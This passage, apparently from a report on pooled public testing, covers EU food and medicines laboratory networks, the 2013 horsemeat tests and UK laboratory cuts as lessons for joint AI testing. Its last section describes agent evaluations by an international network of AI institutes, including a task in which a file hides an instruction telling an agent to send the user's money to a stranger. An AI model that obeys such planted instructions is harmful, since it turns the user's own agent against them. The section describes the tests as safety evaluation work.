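| Who leads | An EURL appointed by the Commission for each field | EDQM as secretariat, with advisers elected by the laboratories |
| Who sets the methods | EU rules and international standards, then EURLs and NRLs | Mainly the pharmacopoeia and the product's licence |
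| Who corrects a weak laboratory | The EURL deals with NRLs, and NRLs with official laboratories | Auditors from other laboratories, who can hold up its attestation |
| Who pays for the shared work | The EU contributes to the EURLs' costs | The Commission and the Council of Europe |
| Who pays for proficiency tests | Participants pay a fee in the pesticide tests | OMCLs take part for free |

The main advantage of the hierarchy is that a particular laboratory is always responsible. If a new toxin is found in cereals, everyone knows which laboratory should look for a method, and every member state must have a laboratory that can be asked to use it. Enough OMCLs volunteered for the valsartan work, but none had a duty to take over radioactive medicines.

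A duty does not guarantee that laboratories have the equipment or skills they need, though. More than 40% of the laboratories in the rye test did not look for mefentrifluconazole. If no official laboratory in the EU can do some unusual test, the regulation allows an authority to use a laboratory that does not meet the normal requirements.

Peer laboratories have an advantage when a problem is new and nobody knows the best approach, as with the three OMCL methods for NDMA. An EURL's recommended method, by contrast, can spread quickly through a whole field, along with any weakness it has. The food rules reduce this risk by allowing other validated methods, but a busy official laboratory has little reason to develop its own method when the EURL has already developed one.

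The best arrangement for pooled AI testing would probably combine the food network's appointed lead laboratory and compulsory tests with the medicines network's peer audits. It should also fund at least two laboratories in each field to work on different methods.

### Public health and diagnostics

The EU has since extended the model to human disease. ECDC, the EU's disease control agency, coordinates the ten EURLs for public health that the Commission has designated, according to its *Three new European Union reference laboratories are now operational*. Six started work in January 2025 and three in January 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU infectious diseases meeting spotlights gaps in lab network cooperation* gives January 2027 as the start date for the last. These laboratories have less authority than the food laboratories. Their task is to promote alignment between countries "on a voluntary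 basis", according to the European Commission's *Member State competent authorities in the scope of the call for applications* (2025).

The European Commission had trouble finding reference laboratories for the riskiest diagnostic tests, such as those that check donated blood for HIV. Its *Scopes of designation and estimated minimum EU-wide capacity for tasks* describes a first call in 2022 for laboratories in eight categories. The Commission designated five laboratories, which left some categories without one.

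## Food alerts and the horsemeat tests of 2013

When a laboratory in one country finds a dangerous food, shops in other countries may already be selling it. EU authorities warn each other through the Rapid Alert System for Food and Feed (RASFF). Its legal basis is Article 50 of the EU's general food law, Regulation (EC) 178/2002, which requires member states to tell the European Commission immediately about any serious risk to health from food or feed.

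### How an alert travels

Suppose a German laboratory finds *Salmonella* in sesame paste that an importer in Hamburg has also sold to shops in Austria and Poland.

1. **National finding.** The local authority takes the paste off sale, asks the importer for a list of customers, and informs Germany's contact point, the office that handles the country's RASFF messages.
2. **Notification.** The contact point judges how serious the risk is and enters the case in a shared online system called iRASFF. If the risk is serious, it must do this within 48 hours.
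3. **The Commission's check.** Commission staff check that the case concerns food or feed safety and that there is enough supporting information. They do not repeat the test.
4. **Distribution.** The Commission passes the alert to the whole network within 24 hours, and Austria and Poland look for the paste.
5. **Follow-up.** Both countries report what they found and did. If an Austrian wholesaler has resold some of the paste in Hungary, the Hungarian authorities can now act too.

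The type of notification depends on the risk and on where the product is:

| Type | When an authority uses it |
|---|---|
| Alert | The risk is serious and another country may have to act quickly |
| Information for follow-up | The product is or may be on sale in another country, but nobody needs to act quickly |
| Information for attention | The product is only in the notifying country, never reached the market, or is no longer on sale |
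| Border rejection | Inspectors refuse a consignment at the EU's border because of a risk |
| News | The information is unconfirmed or the product is still unknown, but other countries may find it useful |

Food fraud does not always endanger health. If a company dilutes olive oil with sunflower oil, authorities can pursue the case through separate networks for administrative assistance, including the EU Food Fraud Network. These networks also use iRASFF, and the Commission reviews every notification in it for signs of fraud.

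The whole system handled 10,490 notifications in 2025, 11% more than the year before, according to the European Commission's *2025 Annual Report Alert & Cooperation Network* (2026). Two new networks, for pets and for animal welfare, accounted for 1,523 of these, more than the whole increase, so the rise does not show that food became more dangerous. RASFF notifications grew by only 2%, which implies about 5,350 in 2025, given the 5,250 reported for 2024 in FreshPlaza's *Fresh produce and nuts lead EU food safety alerts in 2024*. Alerts rose by 14% and overtook border rejections, which had made up about a third of RASFF notifications in previous years.

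The Commission identified 1,755 of the notifications in 2025 as possible fraud, 47% fewer than in 2024. The number fell partly because the Commission stopped automatically treating pesticide residues on imported products as suspected fraud, since the pesticide may be legal in the country of origin.

Combining notifications can reveal a connection that no single country would see. In one case the Commission describes, several infant formulas contained cereulide, a bacterial toxin, and nobody knew at first where it came from. As notifications from different countries accumulated, authorities and companies traced it to a common supplier. In early 2026 the Commission introduced TraceMap, a tool meant to find such links sooner.

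### A false alarm and a late one

In May 2011 a strain of the bacterium *E. coli* was making people in northern Germany seriously ill. A laboratory in Hamburg found toxin-producing *E. coli* on cucumbers from Spain, and on 26 May the city's authorities named the cucumbers as a source of the outbreak. RASFF carried the warning across Europe. Five days later, further tests showed that the bacteria on the cucumbers were a different strain from the one infecting patients. Investigators eventually traced the outbreak to sprouts from a farm in Lower Saxony, probably grown from contaminated Egyptian fenugreek seeds. About 50 people died. Vegetable growers in Spain and elsewhere lost so many sales that the EU paid more than €200 million in compensation.

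The laboratory correctly found harmful bacteria on the cucumbers, but the authorities blamed the cucumbers for the outbreak before anyone had compared the strains. The Commission's check is unlikely to catch an error like this, because a notification can be complete and within RASFF's scope and still draw the wrong conclusion. Waiting five days would also have been a bad idea, because the cucumbers might have been the source. The authorities should probably have warned other countries at once and said clearly that the link to the patients was unproven.

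In 2017 a warning about contaminated eggs came too late. A pest-control company had treated hen houses with a product containing fipronil, an insecticide that EU law does not allow on animals kept for food. Belgium's food safety agency learned in early June that there was fipronil in eggs but did not notify RASFF until 20 July, about seven weeks later. The agency said this was because of a criminal investigation into the suspected fraud. Belgium's agriculture minister accused the Dutch authorities of having known about fipronil since November 2016. The Dutch authorities had received a tip about its use in hen houses, but said they had no evidence at the time that it had got into eggs. Shops in several countries removed millions of eggs from sale.

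RASFF's short deadlines did not help, because no alert goes out until a national authority decides to report. A criminal investigation may be a good reason to keep the suspects' names secret, but other countries did not need the names to start testing eggs.

### Why nobody had tested burgers for horse

The horsemeat scandal began with a survey of 27 beef burger products, which Ireland's food safety authority, the FSAI, collected in November 2012 to check which animals the meat came from. Two private laboratories did the first tests. The FSAI then had the samples tested further to confirm the results and measure the amounts, and it received those figures on 11 January 2013. *Food Safety Authority Investigations* (Oireachtas, 2013), a written answer to Ireland's parliament, reports that ten burgers contained horse DNA. Horse made up 29% of the meat in one burger, sold by the supermarket chain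 Tesco, 0.3% in another, and less than 0.1% in the other eight. The Food Standards Agency's *FSA investigation into horse DNA found in some burgers* (2013) adds that 23 of the 27 products contained pig DNA.

The FSAI published the results on 15 January but did not have to report them through RASFF because, the FSAI said, the burgers posed no risk to health (FoodIngredientsFirst, *Food Safety Authorities Update on Meat Product Authenticity Scandal*, 2013). For the same reason, the companies had no legal duty to withdraw the burgers, although they did so quickly.

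Ireland's agriculture minister told an Oireachtas committee in February 2013 that his department had carried out 7,189 inspections of meat plants in 2011, more than twice its target of 3,055. It also tested up to 30,000 food samples a year for bacteria and chemical residues. Inspectors visited Silvercrest, the plant that made the 29% horsemeat burger, every month. But these controls mainly concerned safety. EU law did not require DNA tests, and the labels and delivery notes available to inspectors would all have listed the meat as beef.

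The FSAI had never tested for horse DNA before November 2012, and no tip-off prompted the tests, according to another answer to the Oireachtas in February 2013. It had already done similar surveys of fish. ShelfLife's *Straight from the horse's mouth* mentions one that used DNA to distinguish wild salmon from farmed, after a retailer sold farmed Norwegian fish at a mark-up of 500%. Alan Reilly, the FSAI's chief executive, told British MPs that the decision to look for horse was "sound common sense". In the Irish Examiner's *Horsemeat tests 'were not part of conspiracy'*, he compares finding the 29% burger to winning the lottery.

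He was probably too modest. EU countries later found horse DNA in 4.66% of the beef products they tested. If that rate had applied to the Irish market in November 2012, a random sample of 27 products would have had about a 72% chance of including at least one positive (1 − 0.9534²⁷). Almost any food authority in Europe could have afforded a survey of this size, but the difficult part was thinking to test for horse.

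At least one company already knew that some of its meat contained horse DNA. A member of parliament said in the Oireachtas debate on the *Interim Report on Equine DNA-Mislabelling of Processed Meat* (2013) that QK Meats, an Irish firm, had found horse DNA on 27 June 2012 in meat imported from Poland, and had six more positive tests after that. The minister said in the same debate that the company had knowingly withheld information about problems in its supply chain. He wanted EU law to require companies to report such findings. AI incident reporting raises the same issue, because a developer may be the only one who knows about a failure.

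### Finding the source

Ireland's agriculture department took 11 days to trace the horsemeat in burgers from the Silvercrest plant, which made about 200 million burgers a year. The affected batches contained ingredients from some 40 suppliers, and the mix could change every half hour. Investigators had to match the plant's paperwork to the burgers that tested positive, then drill repeatedly into large frozen blocks of meat without contaminating the samples. The minister said limited laboratory capacity was one reason for the delay.

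Late on 25 January, a test found 4.1% horse DNA in frozen trimmings labelled as Polish beef. Four more samples of these trimmings contained between 3.8% and 37.8%. At a second company, Rangeland Foods, two of three samples of trimmings with Polish labels contained 75% horse DNA.

The scandal had meanwhile spread beyond burgers. On 8 February the United Kingdom informed the Commission that beef lasagne sold by Findus UK contained 80% to 100% horse, according to the European Commission's *Horse meat*. A French company had supplied the lasagne from Luxembourg. By mid-March, the minister counted 26 of the EU's 27 member states as affected.

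### The coordinated control plan

In a coordinated control plan, authorities in every member state test the same kind of product over the same period. The authorities endorsed a plan for horsemeat on 15 February, a week after the news about the lasagne, and the Commission adopted it four days later as European Commission Recommendation 2013/99/EU (2013). Member states had a month to carry it out.

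The plan had two parts. For the first, inspectors were to take beef products, mainly from shops, and laboratories would test them for undeclared horse. The number of samples depended on a country's population:

| Countries | Recommended samples in the month |
|---|---|
| France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain, United Kingdom | 150 each |
| Ten medium-sized countries, such as Sweden and Greece | 100 each |
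| Denmark, Finland, Ireland, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovakia | 50 each |
| Cyprus, Estonia, Luxembourg, Malta, Slovenia | 10 each |

This comes to 2,250 samples. They had to be representative because the aim was to estimate how common the fraud was. Risk-based sampling cannot do that, as the figures for nationally licensed medicines showed.

The second part concerned phenylbutazone, a painkiller for horses. Horses that have received it cannot legally enter the food chain, because in rare cases it can cause a serious blood disease in people. Authorities were to take one sample for every 50 tonnes of horsemeat, and at least five per country.

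For the horse DNA, the Commission recommended methods from the EU reference laboratory for animal proteins in feed (EURL-AP), whose experience came from enforcing the mad cow rules. EURL-AP's *Horse meat detection* lists a procedure based on real-time PCR, the DNA-copying technique also used to count the genes in gene therapies. The test copies a piece of DNA that horses have and cattle don't. Laboratories also test a control sample containing 1% horsemeat. If the horse DNA in a product becomes detectable after fewer copying cycles than in the control, the product should contain more than 1%. The comparison is approximate, because some tissues contain more copies of the DNA than others and cooking damages it.

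Countries had to report their follow-up checks only for products with more than 1% horse. Small traces can come from a mincer that has also processed horsemeat, whereas a fraudster would gain almost nothing by replacing 0.1% of the beef. Of the ten positive burgers in the Irish survey, only the one with 29% horse was above 1%.

Every positive result was to go into RASFF immediately. In January the FSAI had not needed to use the system because the burgers were safe, but by February the Commission wanted it to include fraud results too, since fraud had no comparable system.

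The EU paid 75% of the cost of the tests. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 19 February 2013* (2013) estimated the cost at €400 per test, limited the EU's contribution to €300 per test, and capped the total contribution at €1,357,500. The DNA tests turned out to be much cheaper. When the Commission planned the second round, it used data from the first to estimate their cost at €120 each.

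### What the tests found

The Commission published the results on 16 April 2013, less than ten weeks after it heard about the lasagne. The European Commission gives these totals, including those for a second round in 2014:

| | Tests | Positive | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official DNA tests, 2013 | 4,144 | 193 | 4.66% |
| Companies' DNA tests, 2013 | 7,951 | 110 | 1.38% |
| Official phenylbutazone tests, 2013 | 3,115 | 16 | 0.51% |
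| Official DNA tests, 2014 | 2,622 | 16 | 0.61% |

In 2013 the public authorities carried out far more DNA tests than the plan required, and more than half as many as the companies reported. Medicines laboratories carry out far fewer tests relative to companies. The food authorities could test this much because the test was cheap, every supermarket sold the products, and the effort lasted only a few weeks.

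Official tests also found horse more than three times as often as the companies' own tests did. This does not prove that the companies were hiding anything, because official samples were supposed to represent what was on sale, while companies may have tested many ingredients from suppliers they had no reason to suspect. Some had probably also dropped doubtful suppliers before testing. But if the Commission had relied on the companies' figures alone, it would have greatly underestimated the problem.

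Results differed widely between countries. France found horse in 47 of 353 samples, about 13%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Horse meat found in nearly 5% of beef products tested in EU* (2013). ESM (2013) reports 36 positives in 288 samples in Greece and 29 in 878 in Germany. The United Kingdom found none in 150 samples and Ireland none in 50.

Ireland's clean result is weak evidence that its market had less undeclared horse than the EU average. Even if 4.66% of its beef products had contained horse, matching that average, there would have been about a 9% chance that all 50 samples tested negative. For the United Kingdom, with 150 samples, the chance would have been less than 0.1%, so its market in March 2013 almost certainly had less undeclared horse than the average. Both countries had also had since January to remove affected products from sale, and the tests could not measure how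 much horse people had eaten before then.

The average for phenylbutazone is even less informative. The United Kingdom had 14 of the 16 positives, in 836 samples, and Ireland had one in 840. The other 25 countries together found one in about 1,440. The tests also covered meat that companies were openly selling as horse, sampled at places such as slaughterhouses and border posts, so they could not show how much phenylbutazone was in the horsemeat that fraudsters had passed off as beef. European agencies nevertheless considered the risk to consumers very low, since a person would have to eat contaminated meat and be susceptible to the disease.

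The second round took place between April and July 2014. The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation of 27 March 2014 on a second coordinated control plan* (2014) left out testing for phenylbutazone and set a stricter procedure for horse DNA. A laboratory first screened each sample for at least 0.5% horse. If the sample tested positive, a designated laboratory repeated the analysis by real-time PCR, using a standard control sample from the reference laboratory, and confirmed the result only if the sample contained at least 1% horse. The Commission admitted that there was still "no validated method" for this analysis, more than a year after countries had begun using such tests to accuse companies of mislabelling.

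At the 2013 rate, the second round would have found about 122 positives instead of 16. Some of this drop may be due to the new procedure, which no longer counted traces, and to the narrower choice of products, which had to contain beef as the main meat. The Commission had also published the dates in advance, so a dishonest supplier could have waited until the tests were over. Still, the drop is large enough that undeclared horse had probably become much less common. Buyers were now checking their suppliers, and suppliers knew that the authorities could test for horse.

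### Who committed the fraud

The coordinated tests showed that the mislabelling was widespread and affected some markets far more than others, but they could not identify who was responsible. A DNA test can detect horse in a lasagne, but the meat may have passed through a slaughterhouse, several traders, a cold store and two factories, and any of them could have changed the label.

Even the Irish investigators, who had access to company records and help from the police, could not settle this. They found no evidence that Silvercrest or Rangeland had deliberately bought horsemeat. The trimmings had Polish labels, but traders in Ireland and the United Kingdom had arranged some of the deals. Ireland therefore passed its information to Europol, the EU's police agency. The investigators did find that another Irish company, B&F Meats, had falsely labelled a small amount of horsemeat for export to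 the Czech Republic. The company said it had not intended fraud. In September 2013 the minister told the Oireachtas that some of the failures had put the reputation of Irish food at risk without breaking any EU or national law.

Courts in the Netherlands, Britain and France later convicted several people over horsemeat fraud, with the French convictions coming only in 2019. The laboratories measured the problem across the EU in about two months, while the criminal cases took up to six years.

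### What changed afterwards

In July 2013 the EU set up the Food Fraud Network, in which each country has a contact point for cases that cross borders. The Commission also began training food inspectors alongside police and customs officers, and developed an online system for exchanging information on suspected fraud. Under the EU's 2017 law on official controls, authorities must look for fraud in their regular checks, and fines should reflect the money the fraudster made. Such fines deter fraud better than fixed ones when a company can make millions from a false label.

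Coordinated control plans became a regular tool. In 2015 the Commission organised one to look for adulterated honey and for cheap fish sold as more expensive species. These plans suit fraud because they can reveal a problem that turns up only a few times in each country. But somebody still has to choose which product to test and which adulterant to look for, and the FSAI's survey shows how much can depend on that choice.

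Ireland decided to register meat traders as food businesses and tighten its system for identifying horses. In an earlier survey by the FSAI (2013), 51% of Irish consumers who had previously bought frozen burgers said they now bought fewer.

Official testing soon declined, however. Agriland's *European Commission orders EU wide horse meat tests* reports that before the 2014 round, the FSAI had done no random horsemeat tests since late 2013, although companies were still testing regularly. But QK Meats had also tested its meat, and the public did not learn the results for more than six months.

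## Loss of laboratory capacity under budget pressure

Official food testing in the United Kingdom was shrinking before the horsemeat scandal and continued to shrink afterwards. Between 2013/14 and 2019, the number of official samples tested for chemicals, composition or authenticity in England, Wales and Northern Ireland fell by almost two thirds. Several of the laboratories that did this work closed.

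### What a public analyst does

Public analysts are the scientists who test food for British councils. The Food Standards Agency's *Public Analyst Official Laboratory System* (2022) explains that, under the Food Safety Act 1990, a public analyst must direct the testing when a council submits a sample for chemical or compositional analysis. Only a public analyst can sign the resulting certificate, which the council can use in court. Tests for bacteria go mostly through national public health bodies instead.

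A council officer who suspects that a butcher's minced lamb contains a cheaper meat can buy some and send it to the laboratory that has the council's contract. In 2022 a test for meat species usually cost the council £150 to £200, plus tax and delivery. The Food Standards Agency (FSA), which oversees food controls in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, gave the laboratories no core funding, and they got most of their income from samples like this one.

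### Why sampling is easy to cut

In 2019 the Local Government Association, which represents councils, said that councils had lost 60p of every £1 of central government funding since 2010. Trading standards, the council service that checks food contents and labelling, had lost about half its budget and staff. The National Audit Office's *Ensuring food safety and standards* (2019) put the cost of official food controls in England at £164 million in 2016-17, or roughly £318 for each of 516,000 food businesses. Food Manufacture's *Food safety inspection funding drops* (2019), citing the same audit, reports that funding had fallen by £24 million in six years and that councils carried out only 37% of the food standards checks due in 2017-18.

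When money is short, a council can drop sampling without much risk to itself. Under the official code of practice, councils should have a sampling policy and programme, but *FSA research confirms sampling decline* (Food Safety News, 2021) reported that some had no policy and knew they were breaking the rules. The FSA does step in when councils fall behind on inspections. *Local authority performance update* (Barnhouse, 2026) recommended that the agency keep this monitoring focused on inspections for now and consider later how to include sampling. A council with one spare officer will therefore probably assign them to inspections rather than sampling.

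When a council pays for a test, much of the benefit goes to shoppers elsewhere. According to *Testing times for trading standards' food analysis as public funds dry up*, a council that finds a problem hands the case to the council where the product was made, which may have hardly any money to pursue it.

### The decline in numbers

The longest series comes from Duncan Campbell, a former president of the Association of Public Analysts. In The Independent's *Cuts in food safety checks mean that horsemeat scandal could happen again*, he counted 17 laboratories, down from 31 in 2000, and 32 analysts, down from 61. The FSA's count of laboratories starts in 2013 and is much lower. The two counts probably cover different areas, so combining them into one series could be misleading.

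The newer figures come from the FSA, including its *Update on GB Official Laboratories Capability Building* (2023) and Pierce (2026), in *Annual science update to the FSA Board*:

| | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Public analyst laboratories, England and Wales | 9 in 2013 (7 council-owned) | 5 in 2025 (3 council-owned) |
| Qualified public analysts, UK | 41 in 2007 | fewer than 20 in 2026 |
| Chemical, compositional and authenticity samples, England, Wales and Northern Ireland | 28,865 in 2013/14 | 10,398 in 2019 |
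| Councils that took no food hygiene samples | 65 in the April 2025 return | 47 in the latest return |

The 2007 figure for analysts comes from *Testing times*, and the others come from the FSA. In 2022 the agency reported a steeper fall in enforcement samples, averaging 79.1% across the three countries, but that figure uses a different measure and includes the pandemic. In 2023 it said sample numbers had been stable since 2019, apart from the pandemic year.

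Hygiene samples, which are mainly tested for bacteria, fell by 14% in 2024/25 and rose by 1.9% in 2025/26, leaving them about 12% below their 2023/24 level. The FSA could not give its board reliable food standards figures for England in September 2026. Councils had begun using a new reporting system, and almost all the detailed returns failed its automatic checks.

### How one cut can lead to another

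A laboratory that receives fewer samples earns less, which may force it to drop tests, stop training people or close. Councils then wait longer for results and have less reason to send samples. The evidence for the first steps in this cycle is much better than the evidence for the last.

Councils say they take fewer samples because they lack staff and money and have other priorities. The FSA also contributed to the fall in sampling by ending its national sampling programme in 2016-17 because it was complex and poor value for money. The programme had cost £2.2 million at its peak in 2013-14, and many councils struggled to replace the funding.

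The FSA blames the laboratory closures on the lost income. It has not published the accounts of the laboratories that closed, but the explanation fits the way they were paid. If keeping one test available costs £60,000 a year, including equipment, accreditation and trained staff, and councils send 600 samples, the laboratory needs £100 from each. If the number of samples falls by 64%, as the national total did, the laboratory needs about £278 from each of the remaining 216. It can raise the price and risk losing more customers, or stop offering the test.

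By 2022, the laboratories had stopped offering some tests or had never developed them. The Government Chemist, who advises on official testing, surveyed the five public analyst laboratories in England and Wales. They reported limited or no capacity in areas that included pesticides, food supplements and materials that touch food. No official laboratory in Great Britain could test for genetically modified organisms. Councils mostly bought tests for allergens and meat species, which were among the cheapest.

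It is less certain that lost income caused the shortage of analysts. The FSA reports that analysts are retiring and that laboratories cannot plan for their replacement. Money is probably part of the problem, since a small laboratory would find it hard to spare staff for training and the FSA now pays for cover while they study. But a profession this small could also have trouble recruiting for other reasons.

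In a February 2022 survey of councils, more than 80% of the 36 responses mentioned problems that had caused delays. The most common causes were courier problems during the pandemic and sending samples abroad. British laboratories send samples abroad when nobody in the country can do the test, and some of these samples have been held at EU ports since Brexit. The closures therefore explain only part of the delay.

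Nobody appears to have shown that slow results lead councils to sample less. Councils did say that cost or availability kept them from ordering some tests, such as DNA tests for unusual meats and tests for mould toxins in cereals and spices. This suggests that losing laboratories reduces sampling somewhat, but budget cuts alone could explain most of the decline. The number of laboratories has also stayed at five for several years, which would be surprising if each loss inevitably led to another. The FSA plausibly credits its own support with preventing more closures, though sample numbers stabilised at about the same time, which may also have helped.

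### The case for fewer tests

The fall in the number of samples might not matter much if the earlier samples were poorly chosen. In 2019 the National Audit Office told the Food Standards Agency (FSA) to establish what role sampling plays in reducing risks to consumers, according to the agency's *FSA Welcomes National Audit Office Report* (2019). Three years later, the FSA still saw no way to calculate an ideal number of samples. It preferred to spend money on well-targeted samples and on keeping rare tests available.

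Better targeting can make up for taking fewer samples. Suppose one product in 10,000 contains a hazard that the test always detects. A programme that tests 28,865 random samples has about a 94% chance of finding the hazard at least once, while one that tests 10,398 has about a 65% chance. If better targeting makes each sample 2.8 times as likely to contain the hazard, the smaller programme has about the same chance of finding it as the larger one.

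The Food Standards Agency's retail survey suggests that this kind of targeting is realistic. *Major annual retail survey leads to action on Dubai-style chocolate, goat meat* describes the latest survey, in which laboratories tested 845 products between July and December 2025. Of 40 samples sold as goat meat, 20 were entirely sheep, one was a mixture of sheep and goat, and one was deer. Only one of 45 Dubai-style chocolates passed every test and met every labelling requirement. A general survey of the same size would probably have included very little goat meat.

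However, targeting works only for problems that somebody already suspects. The FSA admits that the cuts most affected sampling for unknown or emerging problems. Better instruments that screen for many substances at once could help, but the public analysts' laboratories made only limited use of such methods in 2022. The FSA has since paid for some new equipment and techniques, including a more precise way to count DNA.

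Companies could also supply more of the data. Members of the Food Industry Intelligence Network, where food companies share results, carry out more than 50,000 authenticity tests a year, almost five times the number of official chemical samples in 2019. *FSA pushes for Big Food data in massive food safety overhaul* (Grylls, 2026) reports that the FSA wants to make more use of large companies' data, with a board review planned for March 2027. This could free public money for products that companies seldom test. Company data would not cover small shops well, and they seem to need testing more. *More than a third of food samples from small retailers non-compliant* (West, 2026) reports that 36% of the samples from smaller retailers broke UK rules. The FSA also needs to run some tests itself to check company data, since QK Meats kept its positive horse tests from the authorities.

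### Private laboratories

Private laboratories already do most of the official chemical testing in England and Wales, and by 2022 one company accounted for most of it. They must meet the same accreditation rules as council laboratories, and there is no good evidence that their results are worse. The main danger is that a company will stop offering tests that lose money, or leave the market.

The FSA cites the example of forensic science. In 2010 the British government decided to close the public Forensic Science Service, which was losing £2 million a month, and expected private companies to take over its work. Police spending on forensics fell from an estimated £120 million in 2008 to about £50 million in 2019. One large company, Key Forensic Services, went into administration, and another, Randox, suspended its toxicology work after allegations of data manipulation. Trials were delayed,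 and unusual tests became expensive or impossible to get.

Councils buy food tests much as police forces buy theirs, choosing laboratories by tender and buying tests one at a time. A private laboratory can still be a good choice for common tests, but the government has to pay somebody to keep the equipment and skills for rare tests ready, whoever owns the laboratory.

### Have hazards gone unnoticed?

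There is no known British case in which closing a public analyst laboratory clearly led to illness or death. The goat meat results come closest to showing a missed problem, because shops were selling sheep as goat before the survey found it, but nobody knows for how long. *Scottish testing finds Listeria and allergen issues* (Whitworth, 2026) reports that a similar programme in Scotland, funded by Food Standards Scotland, found mostly compliant food, with some contamination and meat substitution.

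Broader indicators do not show a collapse either. In *Our Food 2024*, their joint annual report, the Food Standards Agency and its Scottish counterpart judged that food safety and authenticity standards were stable in 2024, but described the system as "stretched as never before". In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, 97% of rated food businesses have had a satisfactory hygiene rating or better for five years. But a hygiene inspection cannot show whether the spices in a kitchen contain a mould toxin. Authorities that take fewer samples also tend to find fewer problems, so stable figures are weaker evidence of safety when sampling has fallen.

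Laboratories already had the test needed to detect horsemeat before the scandal, so the scandal is weak evidence that closures cause missed hazards, though people often cite it. Lost capacity would probably do more damage after a hazard is discovered, when authorities need thousands of tests. The FSA says the closures have already reduced its ability to increase testing in an emergency.

### Who should pay

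Each way of funding laboratories protects them from some pressures and exposes them to others:

| Source of money | Independence | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Local budgets | The tested company does not pay, but a council may hesitate to pursue a large local employer | Weak, because councils can cut samples every year |
| National grants | Companies have no direct influence, while the government decides what to test | Better for the length of the grant, but one decision can end it |
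| EU co-funding | Less dependent on any one company or national government | Good between budget rounds, but only while the country takes part |
| Fees on industry | At risk if the company chooses the laboratory or pays only for a pass | Income can grow with the market, but companies press for lower fees |

Britain's experience with bacterial testing suggests that a national service can protect laboratories from councils' cuts. The number of laboratories doing this testing stayed the same between 2016 and 2019, and the number of qualified food examiners rose from 40 to 45, according to the *Audit of official laboratories report 2019*. However, demand for bacterial tests also held up better than demand for chemical tests, so national funding may not be the only reason.

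The FSA pays English councils directly to check animal feed businesses, and they completed 97% of the planned checks in 2025-26. By contrast, in April 2025 English councils had not carried out 83% of the food standards checks due. The feed plan was easier to meet because it covered only about 3% of feed establishments, but reserving the money for feed checks evidently also made it harder to spend on something else.

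The Netherlands moved its food testing into a central laboratory system, which according to the FSA took 14 years and a lot of investment. The FSA rejected a similar plan as too slow and expensive for the immediate problem. A central laboratory also depends on a single budget, as Denmark's radiopharmaceutical team did.

EU money can support work that no single country wants to pay for. It helped pay for the coordinated horsemeat tests and still supports the EU reference laboratories. The United Kingdom lost access to those laboratories after Brexit and has had to pay its own national reference laboratories to develop more methods. Pierce notes that an agreement now under negotiation with the EU could bring the two networks closer again.

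Fees make companies help pay for the checks on them, as manufacturers do in some countries for batch release. The Food Standards Agency (FSA) charges abattoirs for meat controls but gives them a discount, and businesses raised concerns when it considered changing the discount. In 2025 the FSA was still working on how councils could recover their costs. Fees would threaten a laboratory's independence least if every company paid a fixed levy to a national authority, which then chose the laboratories and the samples.

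Whatever its source, part of the money should pay for keeping a test available, even in a year when nobody orders it. A laboratory that dismisses its pesticide specialists in a quiet year cannot expect to find them again in an emergency, and neither can an AI institute that dismisses its biologists. The FSA moved a little in this direction in 2025/26, when it gave public analysts' laboratories £317,000 in grants for equipment, methods and accreditation, and spent another £72,000 on training. The grants averaged about £63,000 for each of the five laboratories, roughly the cost of one scientist. Eight trainees took exams in 2025, and if all qualify, the profession will grow by more than 40%.

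These grants can keep particular tests going, but they are too small to replace the income from 18,000 lost samples a year. The FSA plans to review the whole laboratory model in 2026/27, including how to provide extra capacity in an emergency.

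## Joint AI testing by public bodies today

Public AI testers began to organise in November 2024, thirty years after the medicines laboratories did. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each takes part through a government institute or office. The network was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025, when its members met in San Diego, renamed it and made the UK coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The UK therefore coordinates the network, as EDQM does for the medicines laboratories, while also doing its own testing.

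The Network has published three joint exercises, the last in July 2025. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines every member's part in all three and finds no later exercise as of October 2026.

### A pilot and a test in ten languages

For the pilot in November 2024, the members chose Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta that anyone can download and run. The United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore led the work. Korea AISI, South Korea's institute, lists three public benchmarks for the pilot, which cover school mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge in many languages. The US institute ran the general-knowledge questions in 14 languages, and the model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili.

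The International Network of AI Safety Institutes described the pilot as a proof of concept for exploring questions of method. One issue it raised was that small differences in how testers worked could change the results, according to TechRepublic's *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety*. The medicines laboratories had a similar problem in their tetanus studies.

The second exercise, in February 2025, mainly tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore and Japan led this work, and the UK led a smaller part on cybersecurity. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), the full report, lists Cantonese, Farsi, Malay and Telugu among the languages tested. Singapore put more than 6,000 translated prompts to two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B. Another AI model scored the answers,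 and people who knew each language checked the scores.

The automatic scorer disagreed with the human checkers more than 5% of the time in six of the ten languages, most often in Japanese (18.9%) and Telugu (15.0%). Japan and Australia also ran their own tests, but most of the other members worked from Singapore's results.

### Nine institutes test AI agents

The third and largest exercise tested agents, which are AI models that plan and carry out tasks using tools such as email or a web browser. Every member except the United States took part. The members replaced the models' names with letters because they wanted to learn how to test agents, not to rank products. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account.

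Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The members assembled 156 tasks in English, mostly from public benchmarks, and translated them into eight other languages. Kenya wrote ten new tasks about fraud, including phishing and impersonation. The tools were imitations, so an agent could "transfer" money without any money moving. There were three kinds of task:

- **A harmful request.** The user asks for something like a fake passport, and the agent should refuse.
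- **A harmless request with a hidden instruction.** The agent opens a file that tells it to send the user's money to a stranger. It should do the original task and ignore the instruction.
- **A harmless request with a trap.** The user asks the agent to post some tweets, one of which contains a password. The agent should leave that one out or ask.

Singapore ran the main tests on its own software platform, Moonshot, and sent the results to the other institutes with instructions for scoring them. The scorers looked at each step the agent took as well as its final answer. An agent that began a harmful task failed even if it stopped halfway.

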